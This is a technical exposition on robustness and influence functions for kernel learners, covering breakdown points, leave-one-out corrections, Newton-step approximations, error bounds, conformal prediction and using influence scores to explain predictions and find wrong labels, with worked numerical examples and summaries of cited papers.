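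A bounded influence function limits the change in an estimate per unit of contamination when the amount of contamination is very small. The breakdown point concerns large amounts. Kanamori and colleagues define it as the largest share of the data that an adversary can replace with arbitrary points while the estimate stays within a fixed bound. The sample mean breaks down after one replacement, while the median tolerates replacement of just under half the data. Debruyne and colleagues point out that the mean also has an unbounded influence function, while the median's is bounded.

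For kernel learners, the two criteria can lead to different conclusions. With a Lipschitz loss, a bounded kernel and a fixed λ, the equation 2λf = −E[L′Φ] bounds ‖f‖ by ‖k‖|L|₁/(2λ) for any data. By this definition, the learner never breaks down, even if every example is bad, although the bounded fit can still be useless.

A robustness criterion for classifiers should measure whether the predictions withstand changes to the training data. *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems* (2021) describes one such criterion, the angular breakdown point, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2018 for linear classifiers. It is the smallest share of altered examples that can turn the coefficient vector by at least 90 degrees. In an RKHS, the corresponding condition is that the inner product of the old and new fits is zero or negative.

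In the logistic case with seven positive and three negative labels at one input, flipping one positive label leaves the fit positive. Flipping two produces a tie and a fit of zero, so the angular breakdown point is 0.2. The bound on ‖f_Q − f_P‖ is much weaker, ruling out a reversal only while the altered share is below λ‖f_P‖, or 2.9%. A redescending loss does not help with this tie, because nothing in a five-five split identifies which five labels are false.

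Such a loss can help when clean examples still outnumber the bad ones nearby. Li and Bradic analyse when the next step of boosting with decision trees still reduces the risk on the clean data. In their analysis, the weight of an example is the size of the loss's slope. If positive labels carry 80% of the weight in every region of a tree, the step reduces this risk as long as the outliers in each region have at most 1.5 times the total weight of the clean examples. A loss that gives badly fitted points little weight can meet this condition with many more outliers than the exponential loss can.

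Another approach is to discard the worst examples altogether. Kanamori and colleagues study a support vector machine that drops the share μ of examples with the most negative margins. A second parameter, ν, takes the place of λ, and at least a share ν − μ of the examples have nonzero coefficients. Let r be the share of the rarer label in the clean data. If μ < r/2, the breakdown point of the fitted function is exactly μ when

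ν − μ ≤ 2(r − 2μ),

and smaller otherwise. The condition comes from counting. Each class must supply a total weight of (ν − μ)/2, and no example can supply more than 1/n. In the worst case, the adversary converts a share μ of the data from the rarer class to the other, and the algorithm then discards another share μ from the rarer class. Only r − 2μ is left to supply the weight. With balanced classes and μ = 0.1, any ν up to 0.7 is safe.

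Their experiments on spiral-shaped classes agree with this. When the parameters violated the inequality, the norm of the fit became large and the test error approached 50%, no better than guessing. However, the guarantee applies to the global optimum of a non-convex problem, and their algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point.

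## Estimating what removing one example does

The bounds so far limit how far one example can move the fit. To describe what a particular example did to a particular model, we need the change itself: the fit f₋ⱼ without example j, minus the fit f with it. The upweighting derivative times −1/n estimates it from the original fit alone:

f₋ⱼ − f ≈ (1/n) L′_j S⁻¹Φ(x_j), with L′_j = L′(y_j, f(x_j)).

Removal has the same meaning as before, so the total penalty nλ is the same with and without the example.

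### One matrix for every example

The function S⁻¹Φ(x_j) is a combination of the training bumps, Σ c_i Φ(x_i). Applying S to this sum and matching the coefficient of each bump gives n linear equations for c, with the solution

c = n(2λnI + WK)⁻¹e_j.

Here W is the diagonal matrix of second derivatives L″(y_i, f(x_i)), and e_j has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. If we write A for the inverse matrix, the estimated effect of removing example j is L′_j Σ_i A_ij Φ(x_i).

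Computing A takes on the order of n³ operations, and its columns give the estimates for all n examples. Refitting once per example takes on the order of n⁴ operations even for squared loss, where each refit solves a single linear system. With 10,000 examples, refitting takes about 10¹⁶ operations, compared with about 10¹² for computing A. For larger n, where one inversion is already slow, Razafindrakoto and colleagues suggest randomised approximations to the inverse.

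A case with three training points is small enough to check by hand. Points 1 and 2 are fairly similar, with k(x₁, x₂) = 0.5, and point 3 resembles neither:

K = [1, 0.5, 0; 0.5, 1, 0; 0, 0, 1].

The outputs are 1, 0 and 2, the loss is squared, and nλ = 0.5. The fitted values are 0.625, 0.125 and 1.333. The influence estimate predicts that removing point 3 lowers the prediction at x₃ by 0.444. The true drop is 1.333, because no other bump reaches x₃ and the prediction there falls to zero. When point 1 is removed instead, the estimated drop at x₂ is 0.047 and the true drop is 0.125. Both estimates have the right sign but are about a third of the true size.

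### The leave-one-out identity

For squared loss, we can calculate the error exactly. If we put example j back with its output changed to f₋ⱼ(x_j), the value that the fit f₋ⱼ predicts there, its residual is zero, so f₋ⱼ is still the best fit. Removing example j therefore has the same effect as keeping it and changing its output from y_j to f₋ⱼ(x_j).

Changing an output is easy to follow, because kernel ridge regression is linear in the outputs. The fitted values are Hy, where H = K(K + nλI)⁻¹, so raising y_j by one unit raises the prediction at x_j by the leverage h_jj. Write r_j = y_j − f(x_j) for the ordinary residual and r₋ⱼ = y_j − f₋ⱼ(x_j) for the residual after removal. The output falls by r₋ⱼ, so the prediction at x_j falls by h_jj r₋ⱼ, and therefore

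r_j = (1 − h_jj) r₋ⱼ.

The influence estimate has the same form, except that it lowers the output by r_j instead of r₋ⱼ. So at every input, and not only at x_j,

true effect = influence estimate / (1 − h_jj).

In the three-point case, h₃₃ = 2/3, so the estimate for point 3 is too small by a factor of 3. For point 1, the leverage is 0.625 and the factor is 2.67, which corrects the estimate from −0.047 to −0.125. The identity also explains the gap in the first ten-example case, where the derivative gave a drop of 0.352 and the true drop was 0.383. The leverage there is 0.08, and dividing 0.352 by 1 − 0.08 gives 0.383.

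*Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) proves a general version of the relation between influence and outputs. For squared, logistic and Poisson losses, the influence of a training example on a prediction equals the prediction's sensitivity to the example's output, multiplied by the example's residual. Geertsema and Geertsema note that, to first order, deleting a point has the same effect as moving its output onto the fitted curve. The exact argument above moves the output further, to where the curve would be without the point.

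The residual factor is a problem when λ is small. A flexible model then fits every training output closely, so its residuals are tiny, which makes the influence estimates tiny too. The table shows this for point 3.

| nλ | Leverage h₃₃ | Influence estimate at x₃ | True change at x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.167 | −0.278 | −0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | −0.444 | −1.333 |
| 0.05 | 0.952 | −0.091 | −1.905 |
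| 0.005 | 0.995 | −0.010 | −1.990 |

As λ falls, the prediction at x₃ depends more and more on point 3 alone, while the estimate goes to zero.

The error is usually small in a crowded region. In Christmann and Steinwart's simulated data, the example at x = −2 has a leverage of 0.029 when λ = 0.05, so the influence estimate is 97% of the true effect. But the error varies with leverage, so ranking examples by estimated effect can put them in the wrong order. Suppose λ = 0.00005 and we add one example at (100, 2). Its estimated effect on its own prediction is −0.010, and its true effect is −1.99. An ordinary example at x = −2 with a residual of 1 has an estimated effect of about −0.06 and a true effect only slightly larger. The ordinary example's estimated effect is therefore six times the isolated one's, even though its true effect is only about a thirtieth as large.

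The identity is also used in privacy research. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data, often by checking whether the model's loss on that record is unusually low. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) starts from the same identity for ordinary linear regression, where the squared error on a training point is (1 − h_jj)² times what it would be without the point. For point 3 in our example, the squared error is 0.44 with the point in the data and 4 without it. The paper finds that the most exposed records combine high leverage with a large error relative to the true regression line. High leverage alone is not enough, because including a point barely lowers its loss if the rest of the data would predict it well anyway.

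### Cross-validation without refitting

Debruyne and colleagues had already built most of this into a method in 2008. They wanted to choose λ and the kernel by leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores each setting by how well the model predicts each example after training on the others.

The uncorrected influence estimate is a poor way to estimate leave-one-out error. It replaces the leave-one-out residual r_j/(1 − h_jj) with r_j(1 + h_jj). Since h_jj is below 1, the estimated mean squared error is at most four times the training error. If K is invertible, both the training error and the estimate go to zero with λ, however badly the model predicts new data. Choosing λ to minimise the estimate would therefore select the smallest value available. In the three-point case, the training error is 0.20, the influence estimate of the leave-one-out error is 0.55, and the true leave-one-out error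 is 1.70.

Debruyne and colleagues avoid the problem by using higher derivatives as well as the first. They expand the fit as a Taylor series in the amount of contamination ε and evaluate it at ε = −1/(n − 1), which removes the example. The second-order influence function requires a loss with three derivatives. For squared loss, they derive a recursion that computes each higher-order term from the previous one by multiplying by the matrix H and scaling. Each step also divides the off-diagonal entries by n − 1, so these soon become negligible. Dropping them leaves a geometric series for each example with ratio h_jj, whose sum contains the factor 1/(1 − h_jj).

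The result is approximate even for squared loss, because its version of removal lowers the total penalty to (n − 1)λ. It can still be very accurate. For point 1, refitting after removal gives a fitted value of 0. The corrected formula predicts −0.021, while the first-order term alone predicts 0.383.

Their full procedure fits the model with the Huber loss and scores the left-out predictions by absolute error, so a few outliers do not dominate either step. They also choose the Huber cutoff from the data.

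### The Newton step

The correction has a counterpart for other smooth losses. The influence estimate uses the curvature operator S of the full sample, although removing example j also removes its contribution to the curvature. The operator for the remaining examples is

S₋ⱼ = S − (1/n) L″_j Φ(x_j)⊗Φ(x_j).

Using S₋ⱼ in place of S gives the Newton step. It is the first step that Newton's method would take on the remaining examples, starting from the old fit. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse after a change of rank one, shows that no second inversion is necessary:

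Newton step = influence estimate / (1 − h_jj), with h_jj = L″_j⟨Φ(x_j), S⁻¹Φ(x_j)⟩/n.

For squared loss, this h_jj is the leverage introduced earlier. In general, 1 − h_jj = 2λnA_jj, so the diagonal of the matrix A gives every correction factor without extra computation.

By the representer theorem, a fit without example j puts no weight on the bump at x_j, as long as no other example shares that input. In the full fit, that weight is α_j = −L′_j/(2λn). The influence estimate removes only the share 1 − h_jj of it, and the correction in the Newton step removes the rest. For point 3, the weight is 1.333 and the influence estimate removes a third of it.

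The influence estimate is smaller than the Newton step when L″_j is positive, larger when L″_j is negative, and equal to it when L″_j is zero. For convex losses, h_jj lies between 0 and 1, so the influence estimate never exceeds the Newton step. With a non-convex loss, h_jj can exceed 1 if the example's positive curvature was offsetting negative curvature from its neighbours. The old fit is then no longer near a minimum of the remaining objective, and the Newton step points in the wrong direction.

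Whether the Newton step is more accurate depends on how much the curvature changes between the old fit and the new one. The table compares the estimates with actual refits.

| Case | L″ at the removed example | Influence estimate | Newton step | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 3, squared loss | 2 | −0.444 | −1.333 | −1.333 |
| Point 3, Huber loss with cutoff 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Logistic loss, one of 3 negative labels among 10 | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.209 | 0.214 |
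| Welsch loss, one output of 2 among nine of 0 | −0.414 | −0.0323 | −0.0308 | −0.0308 |
| Loss (1 + eᵛ)⁻², one of 2 positive labels among 10 | −0.066 | −0.275 | −0.259 | −0.294 |

Under the Huber loss, point 3 is beyond the cutoff, where the loss is linear. Removing it changes the gradient by a constant and leaves the curvature unchanged, so the influence estimate is exact as long as no other example crosses the cutoff as the fit moves. The logistic case is the earlier one with λ = 0.05, and the Newton step removes about three-quarters of the influence estimate's error. The Welsch case uses the constant kernel and λ = 0.01. The loss has negative curvature at the outlier at 2, so the influence estimate is about 5% too large, and the Newton step removes almost all of this error.

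In the last row, the removed example has negative curvature, yet the influence estimate is too small, and the Newton step is even less accurate. As the fit moves from −1.067 to −1.361, the curvature of the remaining objective falls from 0.110 to 0.084, so the fit moves further than the Newton step, which uses 0.110 throughout. The sign of L″_j predicts the error of the influence estimate only when this change in curvature is small. No estimate made at the old fit can predict a jump between separate minima, as in the case with 101 outputs at +5 and −5.

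### Bounds on the error

For convex losses, the usual proof that bounds the error of the Newton step has three parts, all of which work in H. Suppose the third derivative of the loss is at most ξ in absolute value.

1. The curvature is at least 2λ in every direction, so the Newton step has norm at most ‖k‖|L′_j|/(2λn).
2. The step would land exactly on the minimiser if the curvature were constant. Since it isn't, a gradient remains, with norm at most ½ξ‖k‖³ times the squared length of the step.
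3. Again because the curvature is at least 2λ, the minimiser lies within that gradient's norm divided by 2λ.

Together these give

‖f₋ⱼ − Newton estimate‖ ≤ ξ‖k‖⁵(L′_j)²/(16λ³n²).

The factor 1/λ³ comes from dividing by λ three times, twice in the squared step and once at the end. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) finds the same pattern, including the cube, in several earlier analyses of models with finitely many parameters. These analyses all require strong convexity, meaning curvature above some positive constant, over the whole space or over a region that contains the unknown refitted model.

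The bound is usually much larger than the actual error. In the logistic case the bound is 0.198, whereas the Newton step's error is 0.0048. The bound uses 2λ, the lowest curvature possible anywhere, but the curvature near the fit is much higher because the data contribute too. In practice λ tends to be small. Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that the best λ for prediction is often proportional to d/n, where d is the number of parameters, and at that rate the older bounds grow as n increases.

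Their own theorem asks about the curvature only where it matters. It has three conditions:

- Within some distance r of the Newton estimate, the objective for the remaining examples has curvature at least 1/C.
- Along the Newton step, the change in curvature, applied to the step itself, has norm at most D.
- The product CD is less than r.

The remaining objective then has a local minimiser within CD of the Newton estimate. In the logistic case D is 0.0029 and C is about 3.4, so the error is at most 0.010. This bound is about twice the true error, whereas the older bound is about forty times the true error.

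If the objective is convex, the local minimiser is also the global one, so the theorem bounds the distance to the true refit. Otherwise, the theorem guarantees only that a minimiser exists nearby, and Rubinstein and Hopkins acknowledge that the optimiser may still end up at a different point.

Their proof is for finitely many parameters. They first show that the gradient at the Newton estimate is at most D. At distances greater than CD from the estimate, the curvature outweighs this gradient, so the objective increases with distance. A minimiser over the closed ball of radius r around the estimate must therefore lie within CD of the estimate, well inside the ball. Such a minimiser exists because a closed ball in finite dimensions is compact, so a continuous function attains its minimum there.

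In an infinite-dimensional H this last fact fails. An infinite sequence of mutually orthogonal unit vectors lies in the unit ball but has no convergent subsequence. For a finite sample, the old fit and the Newton step are both combinations of the n training bumps, so, as in the representer theorem, we can run the whole argument in the space that the bumps span, which has at most n dimensions. For a fit to a whole population, we can instead use the fact that closed balls in H are weakly compact, so a continuous convex function on such a ball attains its minimum. The first condition makes the objective convex on the ball, so the proof needs no further assumption, and its other steps use only inner products.

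Rubinstein and Hopkins also work out how the errors scale for logistic regression without a penalty, on normally distributed inputs and with d well below √n. When one random example is removed, the average error of the Newton step is of order d/n², ignoring logarithmic factors, and the average distance between the Newton step and the influence estimate is of order d^(3/2)/n². The influence estimate is therefore worse by a factor of about √d, which is 10 for a model with 100 parameters. With only a few parameters, the two errors are of similar size and either estimate can be more accurate. This fits the last row of the table, where the fitted function has one free parameter, its height.

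These rates do not transfer directly to kernel learners, because the theorem requires the dimension d to be much smaller than n, and the span of the bumps can have n dimensions. The sum of the leverages, which statisticians use as an effective number of parameters, may be the right substitute for d, but the theorem does not prove this.

Other papers study problems where the number of parameters is large relative to n. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) uses Noureddine El Karoui's bounds, which compare the full fit with a surrogate that corrects the leave-one-out fit for the missing example. Up to logarithmic factors, the surrogate is within order 1/n of the full fit for every example at once, while it differs from the leave-one-out fit by up to order 1/√n. Approximate leave-one-out methods need separate proofs when the penalty is not differentiable everywhere,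 as with the sum of absolute coefficients. *Simultaneous analysis of approximate leave-one-out cross-validation and mean-field inference II* (2026) treats general convex penalties and includes proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out with Blockwise Nonsmooth Regularization in High-dimensions* (2026) credits the first version of its proof to an automated AI system, Stellar Colosseum. The RKHS penalty λ‖f‖² is smooth, so it doesn't need these separate proofs.

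### Removing several examples

The influence estimate for removing a group of examples is the sum of the estimates for its members, so it is easy to search for the most influential group of a given size. Newton steps for groups are not additive, because each group has its own curvature operator, which requires a separate inversion.

As a compromise, *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes computing the Newton step for each example separately and adding the steps up. This adds only a division by 1 − h_jj for each example to the ordinary influence calculation. In the three-point case, removing points 1 and 2 together lowers the prediction at x₁ by 0.625. Ordinary influence estimates a drop of 0.219, and the rescaled version estimates 0.583. The rescaled estimate is too small because it computes each removal as if the other point were still there.

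They tested the method on five classification tasks, using logistic regression on word counts or on features from fixed, pretrained models. The regression had a squared-norm penalty, so it is essentially a kernel learner with a linear kernel.

| Task | Training examples | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Natural or artificial sounds | 1,600 | 512 |
| Cats or dogs | 9,600 | 2,048 |
| Trucks or cars | 9,600 | 2,048 |
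| Dogs or fish | 1,800 | 2,048 |
| Spam or genuine email | 4,137 | 3,294 |

For each task they removed sets of 0.1% to 5% of the training data, retraining the model each time. Some sets were random, and others were clusters of similar examples or examples with high ordinary influence. They compared the predicted and actual changes in test predictions, test loss, and loss on the original training set. In nearly every case the rescaled estimates were close to the true changes and agreed with the full Newton step, while ordinary influence was usually too small. The exception was the sound task, where the rescaled estimates also had visible errors. They present these comparisons as scatter plots and give no average error.

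In 2019, Koh and colleagues noticed that influence estimates for groups tend to be too small but correlate well with the true effects. Rescaling by 1/(1 − h_jj) explains both observations. This factor is never below 1 for a convex loss, and if it is about the same for all examples, it changes the size of the estimates but not their order. On the cats-and-dogs task, however, the factor varied between examples. The relationship between influence and the true effect depended on how the removed sets were chosen, and ordinary influence did not rank the sets correctly.

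In a further test on film reviews, with 512 features and up to 40,000 examples, the ordinary and rescaled estimates agreed when examples far outnumbered features, and the ordinary estimate got worse as the sample shrank. On the dogs-and-fish task, the ordinary estimate was accurate only with a strong penalty. Both results match the three-point table, where high leverage causes the error and a larger λ reduces it.

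The experiment closest to removing a single example involved data poisoning. Rubinstein and Hopkins took a test image from the trucks-and-cars task, added it to the training data with the wrong label, and trained the model. They estimated how removing this image would change the model's score for that same image. Ordinary influence tended to underestimate the change, and the rescaled estimate, which is the Newton step here, came much closer.

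Even the rescaled sum is too small for large random groups, because removing a tenth of the data, for example, also removes about a tenth of the curvature everywhere. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) multiply the sum by n/(n − m), where m is the number of removed examples. In tests on simulated data and on the film reviews, this made the additive estimate about as accurate as the full Newton step.

### Changing an output instead of removing an example

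Razafindrakoto and colleagues use the same derivative for a related problem in conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of plausible outputs for a new input. The set contains the true output with a chosen probability, such as 90%, as long as the examples are exchangeable (their order carries no information). For every candidate output y, the full version of the method adds the new input with output y to the training data, refits, and keeps y unless the new example's residual is unusually large compared with the others. For a real-valued output, this would take infinitely many refits.

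Their way out is to fit the model once, with an arbitrary output z at the new input x, and to bound how much the fit can change when another output y replaces z. Let N = n + 1 be the number of examples including the new one. Proposition 16 says that for a convex loss with a continuous derivative,

‖f_y − f_z‖ ≤ √k(x, x) · |L′(y, f_z(x)) − L′(z, f_z(x))| / (2λN).

The earlier bound for Lipschitz losses used the loss's steepest possible slope. This bound uses the difference between two slopes at the current fit, so it is never larger and is often much smaller.

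The same argument gives a bound for removal, where the whole slope disappears:

‖f₋ⱼ − f‖ ≤ √k(x_j, x_j) · |L′_j|/(2λn) = |α_j| √k(x_j, x_j).

The right-hand side is the norm of the example's own bump in the fitted function. Removing the example can never change the fit by more than this. So α_j gives an upper bound on an example's effect without further computation, though it does not measure the effect itself. Removing point 3 changes the fit by the full bound, because no other point can compensate for its loss. For point 1 the bound is 0.75, and the true change has norm 0.66.

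A bound on the size of the change does not give its direction. To get closer to the refitted model, Razafindrakoto and colleagues subtract the influence of the example (x, z) from the fit and add the influence of (x, y):

f_y ≈ f_z − (1/N)[L′(y, f_z(x)) − L′(z, f_z(x))] S⁻¹Φ(x).

Only L′(y, f_z(x)) depends on y, so solving one linear system is enough for every candidate output. For squared loss this formula is exact at any leverage, because replacing an output keeps an example at x and leaves the curvature unchanged, which avoids the error that affects removal.

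For other losses the error depends on how much the curvature varies. If the kernel is bounded and the loss has bounded second and third derivatives, the error is at most of order 1/(λ³n²) or 1/(λn), whichever is smaller. The plain stability bound is of order 1/(λn), so the improvement over it depends on how fast λ shrinks with n. For a fixed λ, the new bound falls like 1/n² instead of 1/n. If λ shrinks like n^(−1/3), it falls like 1/n instead of n^(−2/3). If λ shrinks like n^(−1/2) or faster, it is no better than the plain bound. The same factor 1/λ³ weakens the older bounds for the Newton step, and in both cases it arises because the proof relies on the penalty alone for curvature.

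Razafindrakoto and colleagues widen their prediction sets by these error bounds, so the sets keep the guaranteed coverage despite the approximation. They tested the method on simulated data sets of 200 examples, with the log-cosh loss and a target coverage of 90%. Over 100 repetitions, every method they compared covered the true output about 90% of the time. The influence-based sets were the shortest on average and took 1.41 times as long to compute as those from a reference method that trains one model. Sets based on Proposition 16 took about as long as the reference and were somewhat wider. A common shortcut, which trains on half the data and calibrates on the other half, was the fastest, but its sets were among the widest and varied most in length.

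## Using influence to explain a prediction

Explaining a model's prediction means identifying which training examples affected it and whether each one raised or lowered it. The influence function of a training example is defined over all inputs, but explaining one prediction requires only its value at the test input.

### From the curve to a score

Let (x, y) be a training example and (x\*, y\*) a test example. By the reproducing property, extra weight on the training example changes the prediction at x\* at the rate

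−L′(y, f(x)) · ⟨Φ(x\*), S⁻¹Φ(x)⟩.

The inner product is the response at x\* to a unit pull at x. To score the test loss instead, the chain rule multiplies this rate by the slope of that loss:

score = −L′(y\*, f(x\*)) · L′(y, f(x)) · ⟨Φ(x\*), S⁻¹Φ(x)⟩.

Koh and Liang use this score, except that they fold the penalty into each loss. Multiplying the score by −1/n estimates how removing the training example changes the test loss, and dividing that estimate by 1 − h_jj corrects it for leverage.

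The factor L′(y\*, f(x\*)) is the same for every training example, so ranking examples by their effect on the test loss gives the same order as ranking them by their effect on the prediction, or the reverse order. But the factor also scales the scores. If the model already predicts the test example very well, all the scores are close to zero, however much the prediction depends on individual examples. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) reports this problem on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For more than 300 of 1,000 test images, the computed influence of every training image was exactly zero.

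When the test loss has zero slope at the prediction, the estimated influence of every training example on that loss is zero, which has been counted against influence functions. For a kernel learner, we can avoid this by measuring influence on the prediction instead of the test loss. The training losses cannot all have zero slope as well unless f is zero, because 2λf = −E[L′Φ]. Since a prediction is a single number, we can also add the estimated change to it and recompute the loss directly. If the loss is squared, the prediction is exactly right, and removing an example moves it by δ, then the loss rises by δ², whereas the chain rule predicts no change.

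### Helpful and harmful examples

Extra weight on a training example raises the test loss if the example's score is positive and lowers it if the score is negative. Zhu and Cangelosi call the first kind of example harmful and the second helpful. Some papers reverse the sign. Koh and Liang's own plots show the negative of the score, so helpful examples come out positive, and *Under the Influence* leaves the minus sign out of its definition.

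*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) differs in two further ways. It uses the loss for the label the model predicted, so a positive score means the example supports the prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. It also standardises the scores, which involves subtracting their mean. For a kernel learner with the penalty kept separate, this subtraction turns upweighting derivatives into contamination derivatives. A small positive score can therefore become negative, which means only that the example supports the prediction less than the average example does.

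With a decreasing margin loss, the sign depends on the labels and the response. A training example with the same label as the test example is helpful if the response is positive and harmful if it is negative. The response can be negative even though a Gaussian kernel never is. Suppose three training inputs A, B and C are equally spaced on a line. If neighbours have similarity 0.7 under a Gaussian kernel, A and C have similarity 0.24. With squared loss and nλ = 0.1, raising the output at A by one unit raises the prediction there by 0.83 and the prediction at B by 0.14, but lowers the prediction at C by 0.05. This happens because A's bump also lifts the curve at B, where the output has not changed. The fit compensates with a negative bump at B, which pulls C down by more than A's bump lifts it.

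Koh and Liang saw the same effect in a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so every pair of images has a non-negative inner product. When Koh and Liang left the inverse Hessian out of the score, every training image of the same digit as the test image appeared helpful and every image of the other digit harmful. With the inverse Hessian included, many of the harmful images showed the same digit as the test image.

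Koh and Liang also tested a ranked list of influential training examples in a case where they knew what it should contain. Their data described about 20,000 diabetic patients by 127 features, and the task was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Of the 24 children under ten in the data, 3 had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the other 21, so that 3 of the 4 remaining children had returned, and the logistic regression then misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, picked at random, each of the 4 training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient on the list. The 3 who had returned were harmful to the prediction and the fourth was helpful. This was not apparent from the coefficients, since 14 features had larger coefficients than the one that marks a patient as a child.

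### Dogs and fish in 2017

The same paper makes an early attempt to compare two models through their influential examples. Koh and Liang took 900 training images of dogs and 900 of fish from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One model was Inception v3, then a state-of-the-art image network, of which they trained only the top layer and kept the pretrained layers fixed. The other was a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, for which they computed influence using the softplus hinge at a = 0.001. They chose one test image, a fish that both models classified correctly, and plotted each training image's influence against its squared distance from the test image in raw pixels.

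For the support vector machine, influence fell as pixel distance grew, and distant images had almost none. Fish close to the test image were mostly helpful and dogs mostly harmful, so the kernel acted, in their words, as "a soft nearest neighbor function". For the Inception network, influence had much less to do with pixel distance. Fish and dogs could each be helpful or harmful, and some of the most helpful images were dogs that looked very different from the test fish to the model. (A dog helps in this way when the response is negative, because the opposite label and the negative response cancel.)

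Koh and Liang also looked at the two most helpful images for each model. They judged that the Inception network had picked up the distinctive features of clownfish, while the support vector machine had matched images superficially. They concluded that two models can make the same correct prediction in very different ways.

The evidence is one test image, and part of the result follows from the set-up. A Gaussian kernel on pixels depends only on pixel distance. Koh and Liang note that the Inception model, with its lower layers fixed, is a logistic regression on the network's features. With a squared-norm penalty, it is also a kernel learner, with a linear kernel on those features. So the experiment compares two measures of similarity more than it compares a kernel method with a neural network.

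### Why a narrow kernel makes influence local

The position factor g = S⁻¹Φ(x) satisfies Sg = Φ(x). Writing out S and rearranging gives

g = (Φ(x) − E_P[L″(Y, f(X)) g(X) Φ(X)]) / (2λ).

So g is the bump at x minus bumps at the data points, each proportional to the height of g there. A pull at x can reach a test input either directly, if the bump at x extends that far, or through a chain of data points, each within reach of the next, as B connects A and C.

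A narrow kernel removes both routes. If the bump at x is practically zero at all other data points, so is g, and the only subtracted bump that remains is the one at x. For a training example under a Gaussian kernel, g is then the bump Φ(x) divided by 2λ + L″/n, so influence falls with distance exactly as the kernel does. In the three-point row, multiplying γ by 10 reduces the similarity of neighbours from 0.7 to 0.028. One unit of output at A then raises the prediction at B by 0.002 instead of 0.14, and the effect at C is below 0.0001.

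For such a model, the ranked list is close to a list of nearest neighbours, reordered by how badly the model fits each one. The list may still describe the model correctly, but a nearest-neighbour search would have found most of the same examples.

### Splitting a prediction into kernel terms

The representer theorem gives another way to explain a prediction. Since f(x\*) = Σ α_i k(x_i, x\*), each training example contributes α_i k(x_i, x\*), and these contributions sum exactly to the prediction. Yeh and colleagues extended this to neural networks trained to a stationary point of an objective with a squared-norm penalty on the last layer's weights. Each class score before the final activation is then the same kind of sum, where the kernel is the inner product of last-layer features and the coefficient is again α_i = −L′_i/(2λn). They call examples with positive contributions excitatory and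 those with negative contributions inhibitory.

Their best example concerns a network that recognises animals. It misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the most inhibitory. Each showed antelopes with a larger animal, such as an elephant or a zebra, and was labelled as that animal.

The method is also fast. On CIFAR-10, after 7 seconds of preparation, it computed the shares of all training images for one test image in 0.1 seconds, compared with an average of 267 seconds for influence functions. The speed advantage is smaller for a kernel learner of moderate size, because one matrix inversion gives the influence of every training example.

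But an example's share of a prediction is not the effect of removing that example. If the three points in a row have outputs 1, 0 and 0, again with squared loss and nλ = 0.1, the prediction at C is −0.05.

| Training example | Output | Share of the prediction at C | Change at C when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.41 | +0.05 |
| B | 0 | −0.99 | +0.07 |
| C | 0 | +0.53 | −0.26 |

A is excitatory for C, yet removing A raises the prediction at C. In the refit, B's coefficient of −1.42, which counteracted A, goes to zero. B has the largest share of the three, but removing C has more than three times the effect of removing B.

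Both columns are correct. The shares show how the fitted function arrives at −0.05, and the last column shows what the prediction would have been if the model had been trained on other data. Yeh and colleagues present representer values as a measure of a training point's importance, which does not distinguish between the two. This may not matter much for the antelopes, because a person looked at the four images and could see what was wrong with them.

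### Looking for wrong labels

Influence scores can also help to find mistakes in the training data. Here the test example is the training example itself, and its self-influence is the estimated rise in its own loss when it is removed:

(1/n) · (L′_j)² · ⟨Φ(x_j), S⁻¹Φ(x_j)⟩.

Self-influence contains the square of the residual factor. With a convex loss, the slope of the loss is usually steep when the label is wrong, so mislabelled examples tend to have high self-influence.

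Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails, trained a logistic regression to detect spam, and simulated a person who checks emails in a given order and corrects the flipped labels. Over 40 repeats, checking emails in order of self-influence repaired the data with fewer checks than checking at random or starting with the emails that had the highest training loss.

In a similar test on photographs of cars and horses with 40% of the labels flipped, Yeh and colleagues sorted the examples by |α_i|. They found as many flipped labels as with influence functions, and the corrected data gave a higher test accuracy. For binary logistic regression, |α_i| increases with the example's loss, so sorting by it gives the same order as sorting by training loss. The results of the two tests therefore conflict on whether the position factor helps.

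More recent results are for neural networks. *f-INE* (2025) mislabelled 20% of a set of handwritten digits and ranked the examples by self-influence. Its own method found more of the mislabelled examples than influence functions did, by 3.83% on average, and did about as well as TracIn, which sums products of gradients over the course of training. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, corrupted 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained the last layer of a pretrained network. The 20% of examples with the highest scores included 94.1% of the corrupted ones, though slightly more than half of that 20% had correct labels.

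Li and colleagues define self-influence as a leverage score, without a residual factor. In kernel ridge regression, such a score could not detect wrong labels, because leverage depends only on the inputs. Their version can detect them only if the label enters the features, for example by determining which class's output is differentiated.

Even with a convex loss, influence can miss a wrong label if the model has memorised it. For the earlier isolated point with output 2 and nλ = 0.005, the estimated rise in the point's own squared loss when it is removed is 0.0002, but the true rise is 4. Using the leave-one-out residual corrects this error, but a large residual at an isolated point is weak evidence of a wrong label because there are no neighbours to compare it with.

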